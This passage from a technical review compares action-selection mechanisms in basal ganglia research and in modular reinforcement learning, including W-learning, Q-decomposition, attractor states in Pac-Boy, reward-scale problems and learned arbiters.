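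In *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions* (2025), Rodrigues-Vaz, Athalye and colleagues tested this more closely by training mice to push or pull a fixed joystick, two actions that use much the same muscles. Activity in either pathway predicted equally well which action a mouse was performing. The researchers then picked out 4 to 11 neurons associated with pushing or pulling and stimulated them just after an action had begun. In both pathways, stimulating neurons associated with one action increased the force of that action but not of the other.

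The result rules out the idea that every indirect-pathway neuron weakens whatever the animal is doing. It may still fit the idea that these neurons suppress competing actions, since suppressing the muscle activity for pushing could make a pull stronger.

Other evidence suggests that the pathways do oppose each other in decisions. Cho, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis*, silenced one pathway or the other while mice gathered evidence for a choice. This shifted the pattern of activity in a region of the frontal cortex in opposite directions along the axis that represented the decision. The classic model predicts opposite changes in the overall level of activity there, which did not occur. They studied a part of the striatum involved in cognition, so the two pathways may have different roles there than in the forelimb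 region.

### Choosing a movement or setting its vigour

In a rival account, the basal ganglia control how a movement unfolds, including its speed, size and force (its vigour), while other parts of the brain choose the movement. *Abstract Representation of Movement Parameters in Basal Ganglia Output* lists timing, vigour, amplitude and speed among the movement features that earlier research has linked to the basal ganglia.

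Recordings from the output nuclei offer some support for both accounts. In *Dynamic basal ganglia output signals license and suppress forelimb movements*, Falasconi, Kanodia and Arber (2025) recorded 646 output neurons in mice that reached through a slit for a food pellet. Of these neurons, 72% fired less during at least one phase of the task, and 88% fired more during at least one phase. Many did both, such as by pausing during the reach and firing faster while the mouse handled the food. When a mouse reached twice in quick succession, the pauses linked to reaching also came twice. Falasconi and colleagues conclude from further experiments with light-controlled neurons that pauses release movements and increases in firing suppress them. This fits a switch that works on phases of a single reach as well as on whole activities such as feeding.

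Yoshida and Hikosaka (2025), in *Contribution of glutamatergic projections to neurons in the nonhuman primate substantia nigra*, found a similar pattern in monkeys that accepted or rejected objects with their eyes. Most of the 129 neurons fired less when a rewarded object appeared and more when an unrewarded one did. Swapping the values of two objects also swapped the responses. Blocking excitatory input to the output nucleus with drugs showed that this input helps suppress eye movements. Its most likely source is the subthalamic nucleus. However, the monkeys usually rejected an object by glancing at it and looking back, and the neurons fired about as much before these glances as when the eyes stayed still. Increased output therefore does not always block a movement completely.

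*Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time* (Ruan and Yin, 2026) presents the most direct challenge to disinhibition. In mice reaching for water, total activity in the main output nucleus rose during the reach. Silencing the nucleus with light made the mice reach less often and more slowly, and a 12.5-millisecond pause in its activity was enough to stop a reach in progress. Activating the nucleus made reaching faster without reducing the success rate.

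Total activity can rise even while a minority of neurons pause, so a rise is compatible with the basal ganglia acting as a switch. A failed reach after silencing is also compatible, because silencing the output should open many gates at once, and the robot could not grasp cylinders when its gates leaked. Faster reaching after activation is much harder to explain, because more output should close the gates. Ruan and Yin note that this result conflicts with a recent report that activation impairs reaching.

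The two accounts also overlap, because a gate that can open partway controls speed as well as choice. At λ = 0.12, the robot moved at less than 75% of its intended speed even when the right process was selected. To separate choice from vigour, an experimenter would have to change the output while an animal is still deciding between two actions. Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues stimulated neurons only after the mouse had begun to push or pull, and Ruan and Yin's mice had learned a single reaching sequence. Both experiments are therefore better evidence of how a movement is controlled than of how an animal chooses between competing actions.

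## Rival learners in a simulated house robot

In the systems described so far, designers wrote the formulas or set the weights that determine how strongly each process competes. In *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys (1996) argued that processes could learn these strengths instead. Reinforcement learning gives every action a number, and the sizes of these numbers show both which action is best and how much the choice matters.

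### Q-learning

Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, stores a number Q(x, a) for each action a in each situation, or state, x. This Q-value estimates the total future reward from taking the action, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose a robot takes action a in state x, receives a reward r and ends up in state y. The learner then moves Q(x, a) a little way towards

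r + γ × (the highest Q-value in state y),

where γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. Humphrys used 0.6. If reaching a piece of dirt earns 1 point and nothing follows, the last step towards it has a value of 1, the step before that 0.6, and the one before that 0.36.

A robot with a single learner just takes the action with the highest Q-value. When several learners share a robot, the differences between Q-values also matter, because they measure how much reward each learner would miss if the robot took another action.

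### The house and its score

Humphrys tested this idea in a simulated house, a grid whose walls and doors moved on every run. People walked through and left dirt, and fires started at random and spread. The robot had to pick up dirt, put out fires by moving onto them, follow strangers, stay out of the family's way, and return to a plug to recharge and empty its bag. It sensed the direction of nearby things but not their distance, and it had no memory. At each step, it moved to one of the eight neighbouring squares or stayed still.

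A global score measured overall success. The robot gained 5 points for putting out a fire, 1 for picking up dirt and 0.1 for arriving at the plug. It lost 1 point for getting in the way of family. It also lost 0.1 points at each step if a stranger was in the house unseen, 0.1 if there was a fire, and another 0.5 if the fire was large. Such scores are hard to write. With an earlier version, the best strategy was to jump in and out of the plug non-stop.

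The robot could sense 1.2 million different states and take nine actions, so a full table would have held 10.8 million Q-values. Humphrys had too little memory for a table that large, so he trained neural networks to estimate the values. A single learner trained on the global score earned 6.285 points per 100 steps. The best of several hand-written programs with fixed priority orders (fires, then people, then emptying the bag, then dirt) earned 8.612.

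Q-learning provably finds the best policy if it uses a full table and tries every action in every state again and again, and if the world follows fixed probabilities. The single learner had no table and never experienced most states.

### Four rules for choosing a winner

Humphrys then gave each goal its own learning process, with its own reward and only the senses it needed. The dirt process, for example, sensed only the direction of the dirt and whether the bag was full, so it had 20 possible states. In each state x, process i proposed its best action, aᵢ, and an arbitration rule picked the process whose action the robot performed.

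The first rule was a learned switch, which Humphrys took from Long-Ji Lin. The switch is another Q-learner, but it learns Q(x, i), the future global score to expect from putting process i in charge in state x. Choosing among five processes that already act sensibly is easier than choosing among nine raw actions. However, the switch needs the global score while it learns, and it has to cover all 1.2 million states.

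The other three rules don't use the global score while the processes learn and compete. Each process submits a weight, Wᵢ(x), and the process with the highest weight wins. This let Humphrys use eight processes, adding one that identified people, one that headed for open space and one that followed walls.

The simplest weight is the Q-value of the process's best action:

Wᵢ(x) = Qᵢ(x, aᵢ).

Humphrys calls this rule W=Q. It ignores what would happen to a process that lost.

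W-learning, which Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, had introduced a year earlier, gives control to the process that would lose most if the robot overruled it. After the robot performs another process's action, each losing process moves its weight towards

Qᵢ(x, aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ × the highest Qᵢ in the new state y).

The first term is the reward the process could expect from its own action, and the bracket estimates the reward it got from the action the robot took instead. The winner's weight stays fixed. If it also changed, it would fall towards zero, because a process loses nothing when the robot takes the action that process chose, and the winner would keep changing. All weights start at or below zero, since no other process would overtake one whose weight started too high.

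Negotiated W-learning calculates the losses immediately. It works only if all the processes choose from the same actions, so that each one already has a Q-value for the leader's action, aₖ. At every time step, the arbiter runs this loop:

1. Make a random process the leader, k, with a weight of 0.
2. For every other process, calculate Wᵢ = Qᵢ(x, aᵢ) − Qᵢ(x, aₖ).
3. If the largest of these losses exceeds the leader's weight, make that process the leader with that weight and go back to step 2.
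4. Otherwise, perform the leader's action.

The loop always ends, because the leader's weight rises at every change. With eight processes it takes at most nine rounds. In a test of about 40,000 steps, it averaged 2.3 rounds and never took more than five.

### A small detour

An example from Humphrys shows how the rules differ when there are two processes and two actions.

| Process | Action 1 | Action 2 | Loss if overruled |
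|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1.1 | 1.9 | |

Under W=Q, process 1 wins by 1.1 to 0.9 and the robot performs action 1, for a total value of 1.1. Under W-learning, process 2 wins because it stands to lose 0.9 and process 1 only 0.1. The robot then performs action 2, an opportunistic detour that brings the total to 1.9.

Under W=Q, a designer could get the same result by multiplying process 2's rewards by a number c, provided that 0.9c is more than 1.1, which means c must be above 1.22. But the values may also be reversed, with process 2 having 1.1 and 1.0 and process 1 having 0 and 0.9. The detour then wins only if 1.1c is less than 0.9, which means c must be below 0.82, so no fixed value of c works in both situations.

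Negotiation can still miss the best compromise. In a second example, four processes have these values:

| Process | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

If process 4 leads first, process 3 takes over because it would lose 0.5. No other process then loses more than 0.3, so the robot performs action 3. If process 1 leads first, process 2 takes over because it would lose 1.0. Process 1 would then also lose 1.0, which does not exceed the leader's weight, so the robot performs action 2. An arbiter that calculated the largest loss under every action would always choose action 3. In a doctoral thesis with the same title as the paper, Humphrys suggested that this direct calculation would probably work better than the loop, but did not test it.

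### The scores

Humphrys tested the methods over 20,000 steps.

| Method | Points per 100 steps | Stored values |
|---|---|---|
| Single learner | 6.285 | 10,800,000 |
| Hand-written priority order | 8.612 | – |
| W-learning, each process's own senses | 13.446 | 1,600 |
| Learned switch | 13.641 | 9,601,440 |
| W-learning, full state | 14.871 | 9,601,440 |
| W=Q | 15.313 | 1,440 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.212 | 1,440 |

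The last column shows how many values full tables would need. Where that number was in the millions, neural networks estimated the values instead. The figure for the switch assumes eight processes, although the tested version had five. The smallest figure comes from adding up the number of states each of the eight processes can tell apart, which gives 160, and multiplying by nine actions.

The three versions of W-learning differ mainly in how precisely they measure a loss. In the first version, the fire process senses only smoke. If smoke lies to the north, the fire process submits the same weight whether the dirt process would go north or south, so the weight is an average over very different conflicts. The full-state version can tell these situations apart, but it learned from randomly chosen winners, so its weights reflect the average loss to all rivals instead of the loss to the actual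 leader. Negotiation calculates the exact difference in Q-values given the current state and the current leader.

W=Q came second, even though its lack of opportunism should have hurt it. Humphrys attributes this to the house, which rarely produced conflicts like the first example. Nearly all the processes move the robot towards or away from something. If two actions are almost equally good for one process, they are usually moves in similar directions, so they have similar value for the other process too.

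The thesis also reports that the best robot under the first version of W-learning mixed its goals instead of finishing one before starting the next. When a wall blocked the way to a fire, the fire process had similar values for several directions, so other processes often decided the route. The plug process had almost no influence, but this starvation did no harm because the process that steered the robot toward open space happened to take it past the plug often enough.

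### From single-mindedness to dithering

Humphrys placed the rules on a scale of single-mindedness. W=Q is at the single-minded end, because one process chooses the action no matter how much the others lose. Rules at the other end choose the action with the best total for all the processes. He described these rules but did not test them. He expected them to cause dithering, because a majority could keep interrupting progress toward a goal before the robot reached it.

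In one of Humphrys's examples, action 1 is worth 10 to one process and 3 to each of six others, while action 2 is worth 0 to the first and 5 to each of the others. Action 2 has the higher total, 30 to 28, but the first process may never get another chance. W-learning chooses action 1, because the first process would lose 10 under action 2, while the others would lose only 2 each under action 1. Humphrys put W-learning in the middle of the scale, since one process usually leads but another can take over when its loss is large enough.

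W-learning also tends to finish what is nearly done. With a discount factor of γ = 0.6, a process one step from a reward of 1 loses 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if the robot delays it by a step. A process two steps from the same reward loses only 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24, so the nearer process wins. Tyrrell had to design a stimulus term to get this kind of persistence, whereas here it follows from the discount.

The scale is mostly a prediction, because Humphrys did not measure how often each robot switched goals, and the dithering end has no score.

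### How strong the evidence is

All these scores come from one small simulated world. The hand-written controller followed a strict order, so its low score is not evidence against more flexible ones, such as Bryson's list with adjustable thresholds.

The search for good rewards also favoured W=Q and the versions of W-learning. For each of these rules, Humphrys chose the sizes of the eight rewards with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates. The algorithm tested about 60 candidates in each of 30 generations, or roughly 1,800 trials per rule, and selected them by their global score. The processes never used that score, but the design of the whole robot depended on it. The single learner and the learned switch had no comparable search. Comparing W=Q with the versions of W-learning is fairer, but each has only one best score, which is likely to be partly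 luck because it comes from many noisy trials.

The search was necessary because these rules, like auctions and sums, depend on the scale of each process's rewards. Scaling up a process's rewards doesn't change how it ranks actions, but it makes the process win in more states. In an extreme case Humphrys gives, the wall process has a reward of 1 and every other process has 0.001, and the robot spends all its time standing still within sight of a wall.

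He considered this a useful control, since a designer can raise a neglected process's reward until the process begins to win. But the best reward depends on the rule. For putting out a fire, it was 1.00 under W=Q and 0.34 under negotiation.

### A real robot with the opposite result

Surmeli and Gross (2002), in *Behavior Coordination for a Mobile Visuo-Motor System in an Augmented Real-World Environment*, tried these rules on a Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot with a camera. One process avoided obstacles, a second drove onto blue patches and a third kept off patches of another colour. The score was the sum of the three rewards per step, totalled over seven starting points.

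The single learner scored highest, at 6.6. Negotiated W-learning scored 2.3, choosing the largest summed value scored 1.9, and ordinary W-learning scored 1.3. W-learning with the full state scored lowest, at −0.7, although the full state had helped in Humphrys's house. The standard deviations were between 1.9 and 4.3, so the order of the three middle rules is uncertain.

Surmeli and Gross point out that the single learner trained on the total reward, so it could learn sequences that served several goals and account for the effort of moving between them. Each separate process planned only for its own goal, and the processes' relative weights were the same in every state. The size of the task probably matters too, because splitting up a task helps most when one learner cannot gain enough experience of the whole. The single learner on the Khepera sorted its inputs into 50 clusters, while the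 one in the house had 1.2 million states.

Simpkins and Isbell add that earlier work found negotiated W-learning worse than summing on problems like their rabbit's. So the method that came first in the house does not do best in every world.

### Four needs in one simulated body

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues studied what separate learners contribute while they are still learning in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022). Their simulated agent moved around a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different place. It had four internal levels, comparable to food or water, which started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 per step. The agent had to keep each level close to 5.

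One version used a single network, rewarded for reducing a combined measure of all four deviations. The other used four networks, each rewarded for one level, and chose the action with the largest sum of Q-values. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and received the same inputs, so any advantage of the second did not come from simpler inputs.

Learners usually begin by taking many random actions, because they would otherwise repeat the first strategy that worked. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this phase from 1 to 10,000 steps. The single network did better with longer phases. The four networks did about equally well at every length, and with almost no random phase they matched or beat the best single networks. This is probably because when one need takes the agent somewhere, the other three networks also learn about the place. Conflict between the processes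 thus provides exploration that a designer would otherwise have to add.

In a second test, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20 halfway through the 30,000 steps. The agent with four networks kept the other three levels steady, while those of the single-network agent drifted and did not clearly recover.

The reward formula may explain part of this difference. The single network's combined measure was the square root of the sum of the deviations' fourth powers. If one level is 1 away from its target and the rest are on target, reducing that deviation to 0.9 earns a reward of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. With the fourth level stuck 15 away from its target, the same improvement earns about 0.0008, roughly 250 times less. The stuck level does not affect the separate rewards for the other three levels. The test therefore shows a weakness of this combined reward, but a different formula might have made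 the single network more robust.

The team's follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), suggests that the same principles may explain why people have long described themselves as having several selves. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites both studies in an argument against treating all motivation as one reward. It accepts that a fixed formula can combine several drives into one number, but objects that an animal has to keep each bodily level within lethal limits, and a surplus of food does not make up for a fatal lack of water.

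### Recent designs

*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation in Autonomous Systems* (2024) applies W-learning to a web server that must balance fast responses against the cost of its configuration. Each goal has one neural network for its Q-values and another for its W-values, and the goal with the highest W-value determines the configuration. The W-networks start training after the Q-networks, because the losses they learn from are calculated from Q-values and are unreliable until those Q-values are reasonably accurate.

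*Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) divides a robot's learning by direction instead of by goal. Each group of sensors facing a particular direction has its own learner. When any sensor detects another robot within the collision radius, all the learners recommend a movement, including those whose direction is clear.

Other designers blend the proposals. In *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026), four controllers propose movements for stabilising, avoiding, approaching and exploring. Each controller produces a priority p, and the arbiter gives its proposal a share of the final movement proportional to e^p. Priorities of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give shares of about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. Under W-learning, the process with the second-highest weight would have no effect on the movement.

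## Summing the values of several advisers in Pac-Boy

Humphrys expected that a rule maximising the processes' total value would dither, but he never tested one. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) worked out when such a rule finds the best behaviour. Each process runs its own reinforcement learning on its own reward and reports a Q-value for every action. The arbiter adds up the Q-values for each action and performs the action with the largest sum.

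Q-decomposition suits tasks in which the composite agent's reward is the sum of the processes' rewards. If an agent earns 1 point for food and loses 10 for meeting a predator, one process can handle the food and another the predator. If the processes share a discount factor, the value of any course of action is the sum of the values they give it. This requires all the values to describe the same course of action, and whether they do depends on how the processes learn.

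### Which future the values describe

Suppose the agent takes an action, process j receives a reward rⱼ, and the agent arrives in state y. Q-learning counts on the highest Qⱼ in state y, as if process j were going to choose the next action. In fact the arbiter chooses it, and may choose something else. Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, uses the action b that the agent actually takes in state y, so process j moves its estimate towards the target

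rⱼ + γ × Qⱼ(y, b).

A short proof in Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, shows why this matters. Suppose every process senses the full state, all of them use the same discount factor and learning rate, and b is the action with the largest sum in y. Adding up the processes' targets gives

(r₁ + r₂ + …) + γ × (the largest summed Q-value in state y).

This is the Q-learning target for a single learner that receives the total reward. The sum therefore changes exactly as that learner's values would, and leads to the best policy under the same conditions. Russell and Zimdars also found that the processes produce globally optimal behaviour if they use Sarsa but not if they use Q-learning.

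Requiring every process to sense the full state works against a main reason for dividing a task, which is to keep state spaces small. Russell and Zimdars note that some tasks allow much smaller tables. In general, though, a process that senses only part of the state cannot predict what the arbiter will do next.

### Why waiting looks too good

Laroche and colleagues examined what goes wrong when each process learns as if it were in charge, which they describe as the most common approach. In their simplest example, an agent can go to goal 1, go to goal 2 or wait, and reaching either goal ends the task. If each goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, Q-learning gives these values:

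| Process | Go to goal 1 | Go to goal 2 | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |

Process 1's value for waiting is 0.9, which assumes that the agent will go to goal 1 at the next step. Process 2's value is also 0.9, but it assumes that the agent will go to goal 2. The agent cannot do both, so waiting is worth at most 0.9. But the arbiter adds the two values to get 1.8, which is more than the total of 1 for going to a goal, so the agent waits. The values are the same at the next step, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing.

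The general cause is that a sum of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sum:

Σⱼ maxₐ Qⱼ(y, a) ≥ maxₐ Σⱼ Qⱼ(y, a).

No process values the action with the largest sum more highly than its own favourite. So if each process's highest value in state y is added up, the total is at least as large as the largest sum for any single action. The two are equal only when some action is a favourite of every process. Q-learning puts the first quantity into the value of the action that leads to y, but the agent can obtain only the second. The more the processes disagree about y, the more they overrate going there.

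Sarsa removes the error in this example. If the agent would go to goal 1 after waiting, process 1 values waiting at 0.9 and process 2 values it at 0. The sum is 0.9, which is less than 1, so the agent sets off at once.

The standstill resembles that of Buridan's ass, which starves between food and water because it wants both equally, but it can occur even when the two goals differ in value. If the goals are worth r₁ and r₂ and the discount factor is γ, the agent waits whenever γ(r₁ + r₂) is larger than both r₁ and r₂. With a discount factor of 0.9 and goals worth 8 and 1, waiting scores 8.1 and going to the better goal scores 8. Random noise can resolve a near-tie in an electronic circuit, but choosing randomly between equally good actions does not help here, because waiting scores higher than going to either goal.

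### When attractors cannot occur

Laroche and colleagues call a state of this kind an attractor. With a weight wⱼ for each process, state x is an attractor if

maxₐ Σⱼ wⱼQⱼ(x, a) < γ × Σⱼ wⱼ maxₐ Qⱼ(x, a).

The left side is the highest total of any action. The right side is the apparent value of losing one turn, after which every process gets its favourite action. If the agent can wait, the total for waiting equals the right side, so the left side cannot be smaller. The first version of the paper, which used ≤ instead of <, therefore fits the two-goal example better. Leaving the waiting action out of the left side would also solve the problem.

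An agent can get stuck even while it keeps moving. Suppose it is in an open two-by-two square of cells with eight pieces of fruit around the edge, each worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a move that eats a fruit scores 6.21 and a move to another cell inside the square scores 6.50. The agent faces the same choice in each new cell, so it keeps moving inside the square and never eats.

A theorem rules out attractors if every process is "progressive", which means that no action is ever worse for it than losing one turn:

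Qⱼ(x, a) ≥ γ × maxₐ′ Qⱼ(x, a′) for every state x and action a.

Summing this over the processes shows that every action's total is at least the value of waiting. A scheduler that divides a machine's time between jobs can satisfy the condition, since an hour spent on one job only delays the others by an hour. Navigation tasks can't satisfy it, because walking away from a goal is worse than standing still. Tasks that end while some goals are unfinished, such as the one with two goals, can't satisfy it either.

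A second theorem covers many navigation tasks, but it limits how far ahead the processes can look. A state cannot be an attractor if the outcomes of actions are certain, the agent can undo any move with its next move, no reward is negative, and

γ ≤ 1 / (number of actions − 1).

With four directions of movement, γ can be at most 1/3. Laroche and colleagues relax this to 1/2 in practice, because an agent gets stuck only if one of its actions keeps it in the attractor. For example, an agent might have a wall behind it and a piece of fruit two moves away in each of the other three directions. Walking into the wall leaves it where it is and scores 3γ². Walking towards one fruit brings it closer to that one and further from the other two, and scores γ + 2γ³. Walking into the wall scores higher when γ is 0.9 (2.43 against 2.36), but walking towards a fruit scores higher when γ is 0.4 (0.53 against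 0.48).

### The Pac-Boy experiment

Laroche and colleagues tested these predictions in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze in an 11 × 11 grid with 76 open positions. Each open position except the starting point has a 50% chance of holding fruit. The player earns 1 point for each piece of fruit and loses 10 for touching either of two randomly moving ghosts. The game ends when the fruit is gone or after 300 steps. A perfect player would average 37.5 points, and a player who moves at random scores about −80.

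The game has about 10²⁸ states, far too many for one table. The researchers gave each fruit position a process that took only the player's position as input, which meant 76 states. Each ghost also had a process, which took the positions of the player and that ghost as input and had 5,776 states. Games began with an average of 39.5 active processes, and a fruit's process became inactive once the player ate that fruit. Training lasted a million steps, with 80 test games after every 20,000 steps.

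The processes learned in one of three ways, which differed only in the next action they assumed:

- In egocentric learning, each process assumed its own favourite action, as in Q-learning.
- In agnostic learning, each process assumed that all four moves were equally likely.
- In empathic learning, each process assumed the action that the arbiter would choose.

Agnostic learning has no attractors, because adding up averages gives the same result as averaging the sums, but it exaggerates danger. Suppose a move would bring the player next to a stationary ghost. One of the four following moves would then lose 10 points, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 10/4 = 2.25 points, even though a sensible player would never move into the ghost. This expected loss is enough to keep the player away from two pieces of fruit.

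Egocentric and agnostic learning are both guaranteed to settle on stable values if what a process senses next depends only on what it senses now and the action taken. The Pac-Boy processes meet this condition. Empathic learning has no such guarantee here, because the arbiter's choice depends on fruit and ghosts that an individual process does not sense.

Egocentric learning did very badly with a discount factor of 0.9, as the theory predicts, but scored highest of all the methods with a factor of 0.4. Empathic learning with a factor of 0.9 came close behind, and agnostic learning did worse because it avoided fruit near the ghosts. Two deep neural networks trained on the whole game stopped improving at about 20 points.

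A discount factor of 0.4 makes the player head for nearby fruit and almost ignore the rest. This works well in a small maze but poorly when rewards are noisy, because distant fruit is worth so little. A fruit that takes six moves to reach is worth 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, at a factor of 0.4, compared with 0.59 at a factor of 0.9. With random noise added to every reward, empathic learning beat egocentric learning even when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 for the empathic learner and only 0.01 for the egocentric one.

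Another version used egocentric learning for the ghosts and empathic learning for the fruit. It did very well even with high discount factors. The ghost processes do not create attractors because they only push the player away. They also judge a nearby ghost more accurately when they assume that the player will dodge it.

The weakest method in the experiment was a single learner that estimated each action's value as a weighted sum of the same inputs the separate processes used. It could represent much the same totals, but it learned from the total reward, so when a ghost caught the player, it also changed the values for every fruit on the board. The separate processes avoided this because each learned from its own reward, and a collision changed only the ghost's values. The comparison favours modular learning in one respect, because the researchers knew exactly how the game's score divides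 into parts.

The Pac-Boy results also qualify Humphrys's prediction. Summing did bring the agent to a standstill, but all three versions used the same arbitration rule and only egocentric learning with a high discount factor failed so badly, so the cause was the values that the processes supplied. Humphrys expected a different cause, a majority that keeps interrupting progress toward a goal, which the Pac-Boy experiments did not test separately.

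### Rewards on different scales

In Pac-Boy, one team set all the rewards, and the game's points provided a common unit. Programmers who write processes separately may have no such unit. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language* (Simpkins, 2017) works through an example in which a wolf stands between a simulated rabbit and its food. Moving right takes the rabbit toward both, and moving left takes it away from both.

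| | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Food process | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Wolf process | −0.40 | 0.95 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 1.57 |
| Sum with food rewards × 10 | 7.60 | 7.15 |

The thesis gives 0.72 instead of 0.62, but this slip does not affect the choice. With the original rewards, the rabbit moves left and escapes. If the programmer of the food process uses rewards ten times larger, the rabbit moves right and the wolf eats it. The choice changes once the food rewards exceed 7.5 times their original size, although both processes still rank the two moves as before.

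Measuring how far each process's Q-value for its best action exceeds the others does not remove the effect of reward scale. Simpkins describes a method by Zhang, Song and Ballard that weights each process by the standard deviation of its Q-values, on the reasoning that the choice of action matters more for a process with widely spread values. But multiplying a process's rewards by ten also multiplies this standard deviation by ten.

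Bhat, Isbell and Mateas argued that no arbitration rule can fully solve the problem. They applied Arrow's theorem by treating the processes as voters and the actions as candidates. With three or more actions, a rule that ignores the scale of each process's values cannot meet all four of the theorem's other conditions.

Majority voting between pairs of actions can fail to produce a winner when three processes disagree. Suppose process A ranks the actions left, right, stop; process B ranks them right, stop, left; and process C ranks them stop, left, right. Left then beats right, right beats stop, and stop beats left, each by two votes to one. An arbiter could break the cycle by finding which process has the most at stake, but that requires it to compare the sizes of their values.

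The theorem depends on all five conditions, so a designer can avoid its conclusion by dropping one. Q-decomposition drops independence from scale, which is harmless when the rewards already share a unit, as they do in Pac-Boy.

Another way to avoid this problem is to multiply the values instead of adding them, which requires every process's values to be positive. Suppose process A values left at 4 and right at 2, while process B values left at 1 and right at 2.5. The sum is higher for left, by 5 to 4.5, and the product is higher for right, by 5 to 4. If B's values are ten times larger, the sum becomes higher for right, by 27 to 14, while the product remains higher for right, by 50 to 40. However, adding the same amount to all of a process's values can change which product is higher, though not which sum is higher. Adding 10 to each of B's original values makes the product higher for left,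 by 44 to 25. Multiplication also excludes penalties, including the wolf process's −0.4.

### An arbiter with its own reward

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas proposed dropping the condition against dictators. They suggested a "benevolent dictator", a separate arbiter that serves the whole system, but did not specify how it should choose. Simpkins and Isbell later provided a method with Arbi-Q, a learned router similar to the learned switch in Humphrys's house.

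The rabbit's arbiter receives a reward of 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf, and 0.5 for any other step. Over two steps with the wolf in the way, putting the food process in charge is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5, because the wolf eats the rabbit at the second step. Putting the wolf process in charge is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, so the rabbit runs away. The food process's rewards do not enter the calculation, so scaling them by ten does not change the arbiter's choice.

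Simpkins and Isbell also found that this arbiter performed equally well whether the processes learned by Sarsa or Q-learning. It uses only the action each process rates highest, so it never adds up incompatible predictions. However, it needs a larger table than the processes do. The rabbit's world is a 5 × 5 grid, so each process has 625 states, but an arbiter that receives the full state has 15,625. With two processes to choose from, it needs 31,250 values, half as many as a single learner with four actions.

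The test somewhat favoured the learned arbiter, because its reward was the score that the researchers used to compare the methods. The rabbit that summed values never received that score. The result is good evidence that a learned arbiter tolerates mismatched scales. When the rewards were well matched, the two methods scored about the same, so the result isn't good evidence that a learned arbiter would beat summing in that case.

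Gupta and colleagues combine processes in a sum with learned weights. Each process uses Q-learning, even though this gives it what they call an "illusion of control". They accept this because Q-learning works well with stored past experience, which many deep learning methods need, and they rely on the arbiter to correct the resulting errors. On the video game Qbert, the method did about as well as a standard deep learner and needed less experience.

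In the example with two goals, such an arbiter can stop the agent from waiting only by giving one process very little weight relative to the other. Waiting scores 0.9 × (w₁ + w₂) and going to goal 1 scores w₁, so the agent sets off for goal 1 only if w₁ is more than nine times w₂. The weighted sum then behaves almost like selection and loses much of its ability to find compromises in that state.

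More recent designs also use the success of the whole system to set the weights. In *MLREF* (2026), a language model writes and selects reward modules, which are the separate parts of a learner's reward. The method scores each module by combining the language model's assessment of it with the correlation between the module's reward and the learner's performance. It uses these scores as weights, while still giving rarely used modules a chance. According to *MLREF*, equal weights work poorly because the modules differ in importance and magnitude. Multiplying a module's output by ten does not change the correlation, so the correlation measures usefulness but does not by itself correct for differences in magnitude.

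*Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* trains the four controllers and their arbiter together, with a single estimate of the whole agent's future reward, so the controllers have no separate reward scales to reconcile. However, a designer cannot simply replace one of them with a controller from another project, as Arbi-Q was meant to allow.

Nobody has explained why modular learners sometimes tolerate a changed reward. In *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms*, the researchers replaced a reward that reflected the whole swarm's interests with one that reflected only the individual robot's. The modular learners performed as well as before, while a learner without modules did much worse. This robustness differs from Arbi-Q's because the change replaced the whole reward rather than inflating one learner's share of it.

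### Taking turns

A designer can also schedule the processes instead of comparing their values, giving each one control of the output for a share of the time. The designer then has to choose directly how much time to give each goal. A schedule of three steps for food and one for safety stays the same even if the food process's rewards grow tenfold. But a fixed schedule may give the food process its turn just as the wolf arrives, so a good schedule has to respond to events.

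*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea to training on answers that a grader scores against a list of criteria. The method divides the criteria into classes and trains on one class at a time, instead of adding all the scores into one reward. According to the paper, adding the scores makes different answers look more alike. For example, if two classes have equal weights, equal variances and uncorrelated scores, the combined score has half the variance of either class.

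For example, one answer might score 1 for accuracy and 0 for style, and another the reverse. Both average 0.5, so the combined reward favours neither. Training on accuracy alone favours the first answer, and training on style alone favours the second. Alternating between the two therefore gives clearer signals, but they can conflict, and the length and order of the phases then affect which answer prevails.

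### Processes with different time preferences

A common unit is still not enough if the processes discount the future at different rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows this with an agent that can work or play each day. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two processes' values gives:

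| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

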